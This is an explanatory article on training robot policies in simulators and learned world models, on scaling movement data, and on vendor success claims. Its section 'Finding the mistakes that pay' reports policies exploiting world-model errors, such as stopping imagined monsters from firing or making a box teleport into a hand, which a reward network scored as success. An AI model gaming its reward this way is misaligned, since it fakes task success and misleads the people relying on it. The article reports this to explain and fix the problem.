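People also have to build the simulated objects and tasks. The InternData-A1 collection has 3,185 rigid objects, which came from existing libraries, but only 20 pieces of cloth and clothing, which the researchers scanned themselves. Of its 70 tasks, four involve soft objects and four involve liquids. InternData-A1 says that tying shoelaces and threading a needle are too hard for current simulators. Rewards and tests of success also take work. A program can check whether a mug is on a shelf by comparing two positions, but it is much less obvious how it should decide whether a shirt is neatly folded.

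An inaccurate simulator can still be useful. The network that Tian and colleagues trained on simulated data folded real clothes about as well as π0 did, once both had practised the task. Tian's group thinks many tasks tolerate small errors, because a robot can often succeed with only a rough idea of the forces involved. Simulated practice can therefore teach a robot much of what it needs to handle cloth, even if it has to learn the rest from real cloth.

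MolmoBot's builders similarly expect simulation to provide most of the practice, with real data covering tasks that are hard to simulate or that a planner can't perform. They also think a policy may need data from the place where it is used, including its own failures there, to work reliably. For cloth, food and liquids, they hope better simulators will help, including ones that generate the world with a neural network instead of hand-written equations.

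## Training in learned world models

A world model learns its physics from recordings, so one trained on recordings of a robot folding towels can learn how towels fold. But this physics is spread over millions or billions of numerical settings. If a counter in a conventional simulator is too slippery, an engineer can change its friction coefficient, but a world model has no single number that sets the friction.

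### Predicting the next moment

A robot's recordings consist of camera images, $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, and the actions, $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, that the robot took between them. The world model $g_\theta$ takes the images and actions up to some moment and predicts the next image:

$\hat{o}_{t+1} = g_\theta(o_1, \ldots, o_t;\ a_1, \ldots, a_t)$

Training adjusts the settings $\theta$ to reduce the total error

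$L(\theta) = \displaystyle\sum_t d(\hat{o}_{t+1}, o_{t+1})$

where $d$ measures how far a prediction is from what the camera recorded. Because the recordings include actions, which film lacks, the model can learn what happens when the gripper closes and what happens when it stays open.

Practice usually starts from a real photograph. The policy chooses a movement, the world model predicts what the camera would see, and the policy chooses its next movement from that prediction. No robot moves. Since there is no real outcome to score, another network has to supply the reward. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored each imagined attempt 1 if the robot seemed to have completed the task and 0 otherwise. They ran eight attempts from the same photograph and compared each score $r_k$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

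$A_k = \dfrac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$

Training makes the actions in attempt $k$ more likely if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight attempts succeed, $A_k$ is about +1.62 for each success and −0.54 for each failure. If GPT-4o mislabeled a failed attempt as one of those successes, training reinforces it as strongly as the real success. If all eight attempts fail, every $A_k$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from them, so this method needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time.

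### Pixels or features

Many world models generate complete images. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained a video-generation network to follow a robot's actions. In this kind of training, a program adds random noise to the real next frames, and the network learns to remove it using the earlier frames and the actions. People can easily inspect the generated images, and any policy that works from camera images can practise on them. But the network also has to generate details that make no difference to the task, such as the grain of the table and the pattern on the curtains.

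V-JEPA, the Meta network that did well on tests of intuitive physics, predicts a compressed description instead. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, built a family of robot world models on its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. A fixed network turns each camera frame into a grid of numbers, or features, $z_t$, and the world model learns to predict the next grid. The training error is

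$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\displaystyle\sum_t \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \lVert \tilde{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_1$

where the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences between two grids. The prediction $\hat{z}$ starts from real frames each time, while $\tilde{z}$ starts from the model's own earlier predictions.

These feature models can control a robot without training a policy at all. Someone supplies a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup on a plate. The program tries out many sequences of movements in the world model and picks the one whose predicted features end up closest to those of the photograph:

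$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert \hat{z}_{t+H}(a) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$

Here $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

In 2025 Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta showed with V-JEPA 2 that such a system can need very little robot data. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a world model on top with under 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Given photographs of the intermediate steps as goals, the arms picked up and moved a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. With Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company NVIDIA, the arms never completed the pick-and-place tasks, and planning took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Planning can require thousands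 of predictions for every movement, so generating unneeded detail slows it considerably.

Policies trained on compressed predictions can still fail badly. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) combined a large model that generated images with a small one that predicted features and helped calculate how to improve the policy. Policies trained with only the small model failed all ten real-robot trials on each of three tasks. The small model had far fewer parameters, so its size may explain the failure better than its use of features does.

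### How small errors grow

During practice, a world model's predictions become its inputs, so each error affects everything that follows. Suppose a model misplaces a mug by 1 millimetre at every step and also multiplies whatever error it already had by a factor $k$. The total error in millimetres after $n$ steps is then

$e_n = k\,e_{n-1} + 1 = \dfrac{k^n - 1}{k - 1}$

or simply $n$ if $k$ is exactly 1.

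| What the mug is doing | $k$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding into a corner that guides it | 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| Sliding across an open counter | 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| Tipping, so that small differences grow | 1.05 | 12.6 mm | 209 mm |

A robot that acts ten times a second reaches step 50 in five seconds. By then, the same error of a millimetre per step has led to a harmless centimetre of error in the corner, but it has made the predicted scene with the tipping mug completely wrong.

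Errors also accumulate in physics simulators, but the equations still apply when a mug is in the wrong place. In a world model, a smeared or misplaced mug may look unlike anything in the training recordings, which makes the next prediction worse. Jiang and colleagues point out that the policy adds to the problem as it improves, because it takes actions that were rare in the recordings.

Jiang's group used several remedies. Their model always keeps the first real frame among its inputs as a fixed reference for the layout of the room. Without this frame, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones doubled from 37 to 74 over 512 frames. The group also used frames from a real attempt to start some practice attempts shortly before the difficult moment, such as a grasp. In the tipping mug example, starting 10 steps before the end instead of 50 reduces the error from 209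 millimetres to 12.6.

Zholus and colleagues included the second term in their training error for the same purpose, since it trains the model on its own predictions. When they used it to train models to predict only two steps ahead, larger models were not reliably better at steering a simulated arm around an obstacle. The larger models did much better after the researchers extended the training to ten steps and added sharper images.

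### Finding the mistakes that pay

Policies exploit errors in world models just as they exploit errors in physics simulators. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described this in 2018, in the paper that popularised the current approach. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained a small policy entirely inside the model.

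Ha and Schmidhuber varied the randomness of the model's predictions. A policy trained with almost no randomness survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly less than a player moving at random. It had learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing. More randomness made this trick unreliable, and the policy trained under those conditions averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game, well above the 750 that counted as solving it. Training in a harder, less predictable model produced a better policy, much as domain randomisation does in a physics simulator.

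Even small, random errors in a world model can make the best-looking action seem better than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to grasp a mug, each of which works half the time, and a world model estimates their success rates with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 82%. With only ten grasps, it would be about 65%. Searching through more grasps therefore raises the highest estimate without finding a better grasp.

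Amigo and colleagues saw more dramatic failures when they trained a humanoid robot to lift a box by its handle. One policy learned to put its hand in a lifting pose, and the imagined box then teleported into the hand. In another case, the box slid towards a hand that was nowhere near it. A person would notice these failures immediately, but the reward network scored them as progress.

The researchers used the exploiting policies to find errors in the world model. They ran each one on the real robot, recorded that the box stayed where it was, and trained the model further on those recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. They also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for places where its predictions failed.

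### Practice in the model, tests on the robot

The best evidence about these methods comes from policies that practised in a world model and were then tested on real tasks. Jiang and colleagues compared their system, WoVR, with an earlier method called WMPO, which treats the world model as an ordinary simulator. They tested three tasks on each of two robot arms, with 30 trials per task. For both robots, practice started from a policy trained by imitation.

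| Average success | Franka Panda | AgileX Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| Practice with WMPO | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| Practice with WoVR | 80.0% | 28.9% |

WMPO gained 13.4 percentage points on the Franka but only 3.4 on the Piper, or three extra successes in 90 trials, which could easily be luck. Jiang's group blames the smaller gain on errors in the world model, which matter more on the Piper because its position readings are noisier. WoVR was designed to limit such errors, and its gains of 28.9 and 13.4 points fit this explanation.

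The starting policy probably matters too. The Piper's starting policy succeeded in fewer than one in six trials, so there was little success to reinforce. When Jiang's group started from π0.5, which succeeded in 34.4% of trials on the same robot and tasks, practice with WoVR added 22.3 percentage points. Poor predictions therefore can't have been the only thing limiting the Piper's improvement.

The robots did no further trials during practice, but the group first had to record between 120 and 210 attempts at each task to train the world models. To find out whether this was a good use of trials, they separately compared methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that stood in for the real world. Each method could use 2,500 attempts per group of tasks. The starting policy had an average success rate of 40.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 44.6%, WMPO to 50.9% and WoVR to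 69.5%. On the longest tasks, WMPO brought no improvement, as one would expect if errors compound, while WoVR raised the success rate from 13.8% to 35.8%.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether robots learn better by practising in a world model than in a physics simulator. They compared training in their system, World-Gymnast, with training in SIMPLER, a simulator built to match the same kind of robot arm. They ran each policy through 50 real-world trials of each task.

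| Task | Imitation only | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The policy trained in the world model did better than the one trained in SIMPLER on three tasks and worse on one. This is more impressive because it had not practised the four test tasks, while the SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of them. But the comparison covers only one simulator and one robot, and the two policies had different rewards. The starting policy rarely completed a task in SIMPLER, so Sharma's group had to give it credit for partial progress there.

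Trial and error mattered as well as the world model. When Sharma's group instead trained a policy to imitate the successful imagined attempts, success on the two eggplant tasks rose only to 10% and 17%, and success on the other two tasks fell slightly. The group suspects that the policy copied the world model's errors and GPT-4o's misjudgements.

In another test, they gave the system a single photograph of the real drawer and let the policy practise closing it in the world model. The policy's success rate rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at other tasks. That trade-off would suit a robot that does one job in one place, but not one that has to do different jobs around a house.

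Both of these systems improved policies that had already learned from demonstrations. Amigo and colleagues instead trained policies that began with no demonstrated skill at the task. An arm learned to push a T-shaped block into place (nine successes in ten real trials), a four-legged robot learned to push a cube into a goal (nine in ten), and the humanoid learned to lift the box (eight in ten). Separate controllers kept the walking robots upright, so the policies did not have to learn balance.

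On the humanoid, a policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded seven times, too close to the eight successes with practice to show that practice helped. The cube gives better evidence, because the imitating policy brought it close to the goal in six of ten trials but never pushed it fully in. A policy can evidently use a world model to get further than the people or robots in the demonstrations.

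### Minecraft and worlds made to order

Games allow much longer tests than robots do. In 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4, an agent for the building game Minecraft, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It practised in a world model and never played the real game during training. The test was to start with nothing and find a diamond within an hour, which takes many steps, such as cutting wood, making tools and digging. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of games, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. It was the first agent to do so after learning from recordings alone.

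Another finding may matter more for robots. When the researchers kept the keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. V-JEPA 2 showed a similar result in the physical world. A network can learn how scenes change from large amounts of ordinary video, and what the controls do from a much smaller set of recordings that include actions.

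DeepMind's Genie models generate a world from a written description rather than reproducing a particular game or laboratory. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) describes scenes that a user can explore with a keyboard while the model generates 24 frames a second. DeepMind tested SIMA 2, an agent based on its Gemini language model, in some of these worlds. SIMA 2 had learned from recordings of people playing commercial video games, labelled with written instructions. According to DeepMind, it could find its way around the unfamiliar worlds and carry out instructions in them. DeepMind also said that SIMA 2 had practised in Genie worlds on tasks that Gemini set and scored. The test covered transfer from one virtual world to another and did not involve a robot.

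DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that it adds sound and spoken dialogue, and that users can change the weather or add people and objects while the scene runs. DeepMind also claims that it simulates collisions and aerodynamics more accurately and makes human movement more natural.

Reports differ on how long its scenes stay consistent. The Indian Express gives a limit of two minutes, double that of Genie 3, but The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* had already credited the older model with multiple minutes. The comparison may be with Project Genie, the experimental version of Genie 3 opened to paying users in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*), which reportedly limited each session to 60 seconds. Two minutes is long enough for a task such as carrying tea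 across a kitchen, but too short for cooking a meal. DeepMind also acknowledges that details can drift and objects can change or vanish, especially in longer sessions, after several edits or when the user moves around.

In Genie 4's robot demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest language model, broke tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that researchers could preview robot scenarios before trying them for real. The published accounts describe no robot that learned from these simulations. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports only that such worlds could train agents like SIMA. The controls are another obstacle, because users steer with a keyboard and typed requests, as ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) explains, whereas training a robot hand requires simulating what happens when it grips slightly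 harder.

### How far more computation helps

Zholus and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on whether larger world models will solve these problems. Their October 2026 study used 6,692 hours of robot recordings with actions, from 12 kinds of robot. They trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion settings and measured how well each predicted nine steps ahead in unfamiliar scenes. The lowest error at each level of computation followed a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error falls as training grows:

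$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $E$ is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. The group fitted the formula to models with up to 2 billion settings, and it predicted the errors of the two larger models well.

For recordings from a real robot, the fitted error limit $E$ was 0.218. With the published constants, the formula gives errors of roughly 0.26, 0.23 and 0.22 for $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations. The largest model used nearly $10^{23}$, so another tenfold increase would barely reduce the error. Zholus's group concludes that it needs more data and greater variety in that data. But the limit also depends partly on how the models are trained. It fell when the group trained them to predict further ahead, and better training methods could lower it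 again.

Models with lower prediction error were also better at control. In simulated kitchens, models could guide an arm to a position after about $10^{20}$ training operations. Doing so without dropping a held object took about $3 \times 10^{20}$, and getting around an obstacle took about $10^{21}$. Pushing an object towards a target took about $10^{22}$, a hundred times as much as moving the arm. Contact with loose objects is hard to predict for both learned models and hand-written simulators.

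The group then tested the models on a real arm, along with the robot foundation model π0.5:

| Success rate | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion settings | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion settings | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

These numbers do not show which system is better, because RoboJEPA got a photograph of the finished task while π0.5 got written instructions. Zholus's group suspects that words such as "lift" were rare in π0.5's training data. The comparison between the two RoboJEPA models is fairer. Doubling the size improved results on every task, but the larger model still failed nearly three quarters of its attempts to move an object from one place to another. It also needed several seconds to plan on multiple processors, which is too slow to react when a cup slips.

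### Checking a generated kitchen

A serious objection to training in generated worlds is that there may be nothing to check them against. If Genie generates a kitchen where tea spills to the left, there is no real kitchen in which to test whether it should have spilled to the right. Realistic images aren't evidence of correct physics, since the imagined box that jumped into the humanoid's hand also looked realistic. The problem gets worse when another network sets the tasks and scores the attempts, as Gemini did for SIMA 2, because both networks could fail to detect the same impossible event.

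The objection applies much less to a model of a particular robot in a particular room. Engineers can set aside some recordings and compare the model's predictions with them, as Zholus's group did. They can also run the policy on the robot and correct the model where its predictions were wrong. Amigo's seven rounds of repairs show that this can remove specific errors, but the number of rounds suggests that other exploits remained after some were fixed.

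The clearest measurement comes from the LIBERO comparison by Jiang and colleagues. A world model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy produced a new policy that succeeded 75.8% of the time on two groups of tasks. Adding another 1,000 attempts by the original policy raised success to only 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Recordings of the current policy, including its new mistakes, were therefore more useful than further recordings of the old one. The researchers did not use this step on their real robots because it would have taken too long.

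Real trials are therefore a good answer to the objection for anyone who has the robot and the room, but they require some of the physical experience that the model was meant to replace. The best available test of an invented kitchen is indirect: training a policy in it and seeing whether the policy works better in real kitchens. Sharma's group ran a similar test with imagined tasks on a real arm.

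### A million imagined squeezes

A policy trained in a world model can learn behaviour that nobody recorded, because the model can combine its recordings. If one recording shows a robot turning a full cup slowly and another shows it walking round a chair, the policy may learn to carry tea round the chair. The policy can also try bad actions without breaking anything, and find better sequences of actions than any in the data. The four-legged robot that got its cube into the goal benefited from this kind of practice.

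But practice in the model does not provide new information about the world. Suppose a robot records the force and outcome of 10,000 grips on paper cups, including 100 hard squeezes. If a hard squeeze buckles a cup 90% of the time, 84 of those 100 cups might buckle by chance. A world model trained only on these recordings would estimate the risk at about 84%, and the average would stay about the same even if a policy squeezed a million simulated cups. If the recordings contained no hard squeezes, the model would have to extrapolate from gentler grips or other objects, and a million repetitions would only make the estimate look more certain.

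## Recording human and robot movement as training data

Training a policy in a world model still requires recordings of real interactions, such as a gripper crushing a paper cup. Companies and laboratories now collect recordings of movement in bulk. Some pay people to steer robots, some hand out grippers that people can use without a robot, and some only put a camera on people's heads. The cheaper methods tend to produce more varied recordings, but these contain less of the information a robot needs to move.

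### Robots, grippers and head cameras

Teleoperation gives the most complete recordings, though they usually lack what the operator would have felt doing the task by hand. The recordings include the robot's own commands, so a policy for the same kind of robot can train on them without conversion.

The main drawback is the money and time required. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi et al., 2026) puts the price of even a cheap two-armed station at about $20,000. Each hour of recording also takes an hour of a trained operator's time, as well as scene preparation and repairs. DROID, a public collection of 350 hours, took 50 people 12 months, or seven hours of recording each. Robots under remote control also move slowly and spend a lot of time standing still. In the data used for *HumanScale*, 100 hours of robot recordings contained about 8,000 separate movement sequences, or one every 45 seconds, while 100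 hours of human video contained about 45,000, or one every eight seconds.

The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) records movement without a robot. A person does the task with a hand-held gripper like a robot's, while cameras record the scene and the gripper's path. Because there is no robot arm, the recordings have no joint positions or motor commands, and they include grip force only if the device has force sensors. But people can take such grippers anywhere. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, factories and offices, and outdoors.

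At that scale, even describing the recordings is difficult. Training a policy to follow instructions requires a description of each movement, and people normally cut the recordings into tasks and write the descriptions themselves. Xiaomi's researchers instead cut them into clips of equal length and had another network describe what changed in each, which took about two weeks. The descriptions were more like "the cup is now on the shelf" than "put the cup on the shelf", so the model later needed separate training on ordinary requests.

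Generalist, an American company that trains robot models, also relies on devices that people wear or hold. It argues that these capture faster and more fluid movement than teleoperation, in which operators have to cope with delays, a poor view and no sense of force. This is plausible, and it matters for tasks such as catching a cup as it tips, which an operator might never be able to demonstrate because of the delay.

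Egocentric video, filmed from the head or chest of someone doing a task, needs only a camera. The company Build AI gave head-mounted cameras to 14,228 factory workers and collected 100,405 hours of video, according to figures that Ma's group compiled. That is again about seven hours per person, but from 285 times as many people as recorded DROID. Video from the web costs nothing to film, but someone still has to pay for the computing and checks that remove duplicates, useless clips and private material.

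Video contains no action data, but software can partly fill this gap by estimating the hand's position in each frame and converting it into the position and opening of an imaginary robot gripper. Ma's group used these estimates as if they were recorded robot movements. The estimates show, with some error, how a hand moves round a mug, but not how hard it grips.

### From a person's hand to a robot's arm

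A person's arm and a robot's have different lengths and joints, so a robot that copied a person's joint angles would miss the mug. Engineers usually describe how the hand or gripper moves and ignore the rest of the arm. In Xiaomi's system, the action for a moment $i$ steps ahead is

$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,\hat{T}_{t+i}$

where $T_t$ is the gripper's present position and orientation and $\hat{T}_{t+i}$ is where it should be at that later moment. The formula gives the second as seen from the first. If someone moves a hand-held gripper 5 centimetres towards a mug, the stored action is "5 centimetres forward", and the robot's own controller works out which joints to turn. *Mind to Hand* (2025), which describes a model from the robot maker Astribot, uses the same kind of action. Opening a cabinet then looks much the same to the network whichever robot does it and wherever the cabinet stands.

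Contact force is harder to transfer between robots. Suppose two robots receive the same command and both push a cup 2 millimetres too far against a wall. If the first arm gives way like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, it presses with $1{,}000 \times 0.002 = 2$ newtons. If the second arm is ten times stiffer, it presses with 20 newtons. That might crush a paper cup that would survive the first push, even though both robots followed the recorded path equally well.

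*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how much work remains when a robot uses data or a model from a different body. A shorter arm may be unable to follow the same path, or may hit something along the way. A different gripper touches the object in different places. Touch sensors alone don't solve the problem, because the same reading can mean a different contact on another robot. This engineering work is often hidden, so two systems with the same success rate may have needed very different amounts of adjustment, new data and human intervention.

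Domae's group sorted 21 systems and families of methods by what they share between robots and where most of the remaining work lies. They put none in the category for stopping safely and recovering after a failure, which they take as a sign that researchers have neglected the problem rather than solved it. The classification is rough, since the three raters initially agreed on where the work remained in only 10 of the 21 cases. But it is a useful check on counting hours of recordings, because even a million hours of people working with their hands include no examples of a robot having to decide what to do after dropping a cup.

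The hand-held grippers may have reduced Xiaomi's need for robot recordings, but the company still made a great many. After pretraining, the first stage of training, its model was trained on about 10,000 more hours of data. More than 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own robots, over twice as many as in AgiBot World, a well-known public collection recorded with a fleet of 100 robots.

### Hours collected so far

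| Collection | Date | Hours | Method | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | Teleoperation | Ma and colleagues |
| π0's training data | 2024 | Over 10,000 | Teleoperation | Company claim, via Ma and colleagues |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 | Teleoperation | Ma and colleagues |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | Mainly hand-held or worn devices | Company claim |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Hand-held or worn devices | Company claim |
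| Egocentric-100K | 2026 | 100,405 | Head cameras in factories | Build AI, via Ma and colleagues |
| HumanNet | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | Web video, over 800,000 hours of it egocentric | Ma and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2026 | Over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers | Company claim |
| GEN-1.5 | August 2026 | No total published | Hand-held or worn devices | Company claim |

GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 are Generalist's models. Generalist claimed in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) that it was adding over 10,000 hours of recordings a week. At that rate it would have added about 220,000 hours in the five months before GEN-1, so its two totals are at least consistent, though outsiders can't inspect the recordings.

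Adding up the hours in the table would be a mistake because they are not interchangeable. An hour from DROID contains a robot's actual commands, while an hour from HumanNet may show someone peeling potatoes with one hand out of view. Engineers need to know how much a robot improves with each additional hour of a particular kind of data.

### What another thousand hours buys

Scaling laws are an attempt to answer that in advance. Generalist trained networks on different amounts of movement data, gave each the same further training on particular jobs, and measured how badly each then predicted the next movement in recordings it had not seen. For a collection of $D$ recorded movements, the error followed

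$L(D) = \left(\dfrac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$

where $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each job. Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$, however large the collection already is. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, each doubling would reduce the error by 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

Generalist uses its formula to predict how well a model would handle clothes after training on a billion recorded movements. Unlike the law that Zholus and colleagues fitted to world models, the formula has no term for error that more training can't remove. It therefore implies that a model could eventually predict movements perfectly, even though two people folding the same shirt won't make identical movements. A curve like this can be accurate for the next doubling of the data but inaccurate over ten doublings.

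Ma and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in egocentric video:

$L = a - b \ln D$

On tasks that the robot had not practised, their model's error was 0.0234 after 100 hours of video and 0.0204 after 5,000. A line through those two points gives

$b = \dfrac{0.0234 - 0.0204}{\ln(5{,}000/100)} \approx 0.00077$

so each doubling of the video lowers the error by $0.00077 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.0005. The first fiftyfold increase lowered it by 0.0030. Lowering it by another 0.0030 would take fifty times as much again, or 250,000 hours. Collections of that size now exist, but nobody knows whether the line continues that far. It must bend eventually, because it would otherwise predict an error below zero.

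More hours of data also help only if the network is large enough to use them. Generalist reports that a model with a billion settings soon stopped improving, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. The company advertises the volume of its data, but it also found that quality and variety mattered more.

Prediction error is an imperfect measure of whether a robot can do a task. A policy can match people's movements closely on average and still close its fingers a centimetre short of the cup. Xiaomi's researchers tested the link between prediction error and task success on real robots. They started with five copies of a network already trained on images and text, trained four of them on different amounts of gripper data, and then trained all five on the same robot recordings. The robots had to store shoes, pack a bag, clear a table and tidy a sofa in rooms they had not seen before.

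| Gripper data in the first stage | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

This is good evidence that movements recorded without a robot can help a robot. The robots never managed to store the shoes without the gripper data, but they succeeded 75% of the time with 20,000 hours of it. Most of the benefit came early, with the first 2,500 hours adding 27 percentage points and the next 17,500 adding 22. Xiaomi's team sees no sign of a limit, which is fair within this test, but the test used only about a fifth of the team's data because of the cost of computing. A larger model also helped, as the one with ten billion parameters scored 79% and the one with two billion scored 61%.

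The robot recordings included the four tasks, so only the rooms and objects were new. In a simulated kitchen test, Xiaomi's full model completed 80.2% of simple tasks and 32.1% of unfamiliar combinations of steps. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated test that also covers precision, memory and long tasks, it had the best average of the ten models compared but succeeded only 13.9% of the time.

### Human video against robot recordings

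Ma's group asked whether 5,000 hours of first-person video could be a better starting point for training a robot than 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The robot recordings have the apparent advantage of containing commands from real machines.

The group trained the same kind of network, originally a video generator, on each collection to predict both upcoming camera images and the movements of the hand or gripper. They then trained both versions on 1,500 demonstrations from AgiBot World, 100 for each of 15 tasks, and measured how well each version predicted the robot's movements in new recordings of those tasks and of 25 others.

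| Error in predicting movements | Practised tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings first | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of egocentric video first | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

The difference was small on practised tasks, but on new tasks the version that started with video had about 20% less error. Adding more robot recordings had hardly helped the other version on new tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to variety. Their robot recordings came from a limited number of laboratories and scripted tasks, whereas the video showed people handling many different objects in homes, workshops and kitchens.

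The paper's abstract reports larger gains from egocentric video, with 24% lower error and success rates on a real robot that are 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher. These figures appear in a passage about the comparison with robot data, but according to the body of the paper, they are gains over a network that had neither kind of pretraining. On a real robot, the version pretrained on video succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones, compared with 40.0% and 0% for the version without pretraining. The group reports no real-robot trials of the version pretrained on robot recordings, so the evidence that video beats robot data comes entirely from measurements of prediction error.

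The comparison also depends on which hours of video and robot recordings the researchers used. They chose the video for its variety and kept the test tasks out of the robot recordings. Video of daily life probably shows people doing many of those tasks, such as putting down cups. That is a legitimate advantage of video, but it means that more varied robot recordings might have done better. Ma's group calls the results preliminary and has so far tested only one type of network.

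Even so, the study is evidence that robots can learn from recordings that don't come from robots. Video seems to be a good source of variety, and a much smaller number of robot recordings can then supply the commands, as with V-JEPA 2.

### When a millimetre matters

Variety is less helpful when the task never changes but leaves little room for error, such as putting a peg in a hole. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations an imitation policy needs as the hole gets tighter. They worked in a physics simulator, where they could set the clearance exactly and collect as many demonstrations as they liked from a program that knew where everything was. Their results fit

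$\log_2 N = \dfrac{m}{P - c} + n$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $P$ is the clearance in millimetres, and $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants that depend on the success rate required. The constant $c$ is a limit. As the clearance approaches it, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the number of demonstrations. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. The published constants give roughly these numbers:

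| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations, since nobody trained a policy on 29 million demonstrations. Still, going from 5 millimetres to 4, a small change for a carpenter, means a policy needs more than ninety times as much data to succeed nine times in ten.

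The limit depends on the whole system, so engineers can change it. When Xu's group removed the camera on the robot's wrist, $c$ rose to 3.85 millimetres. When they changed the style of the demonstrations, it fell to 1.27 millimetres. The original program lined the peg up carefully, made extra corrections at the mouth of the hole, and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 millimetres of clearance. The new program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only the successful demonstrations. These were easier to imitate because, in the original demonstrations, similar-looking images could lead to different movements.

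This doesn't refute the scaling results from Xiaomi or Generalist, because Xu and colleagues trained small policies from scratch on three simulated tasks, and a network already trained on 100,000 hours of handling might need far fewer demonstrations. But their study shows that a better camera or a clearer demonstration can help more than a huge number of extra recordings. They also warn that prediction error doesn't reliably track success, which is a reason for caution about any scaling law that uses it.

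### A claim of 99%

Generalist claims that pretraining on half a million hours has already brought some tasks close to perfect. In April 2026 it announced that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on tasks where GEN-0 averaged 64%, after only about an hour of robot data for each task. The company published the full comparison for three tasks:

| Company's own tests | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
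| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The column averages match the company's headline figures of 19%, 64% and 99%, so those figures seem to describe these three jobs. All three are repetitive and done at a fixed station, where one would expect a robot to do best. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach such rates on every task the company tried. The company also credits the result to several changes besides more data, including practice by the robot.

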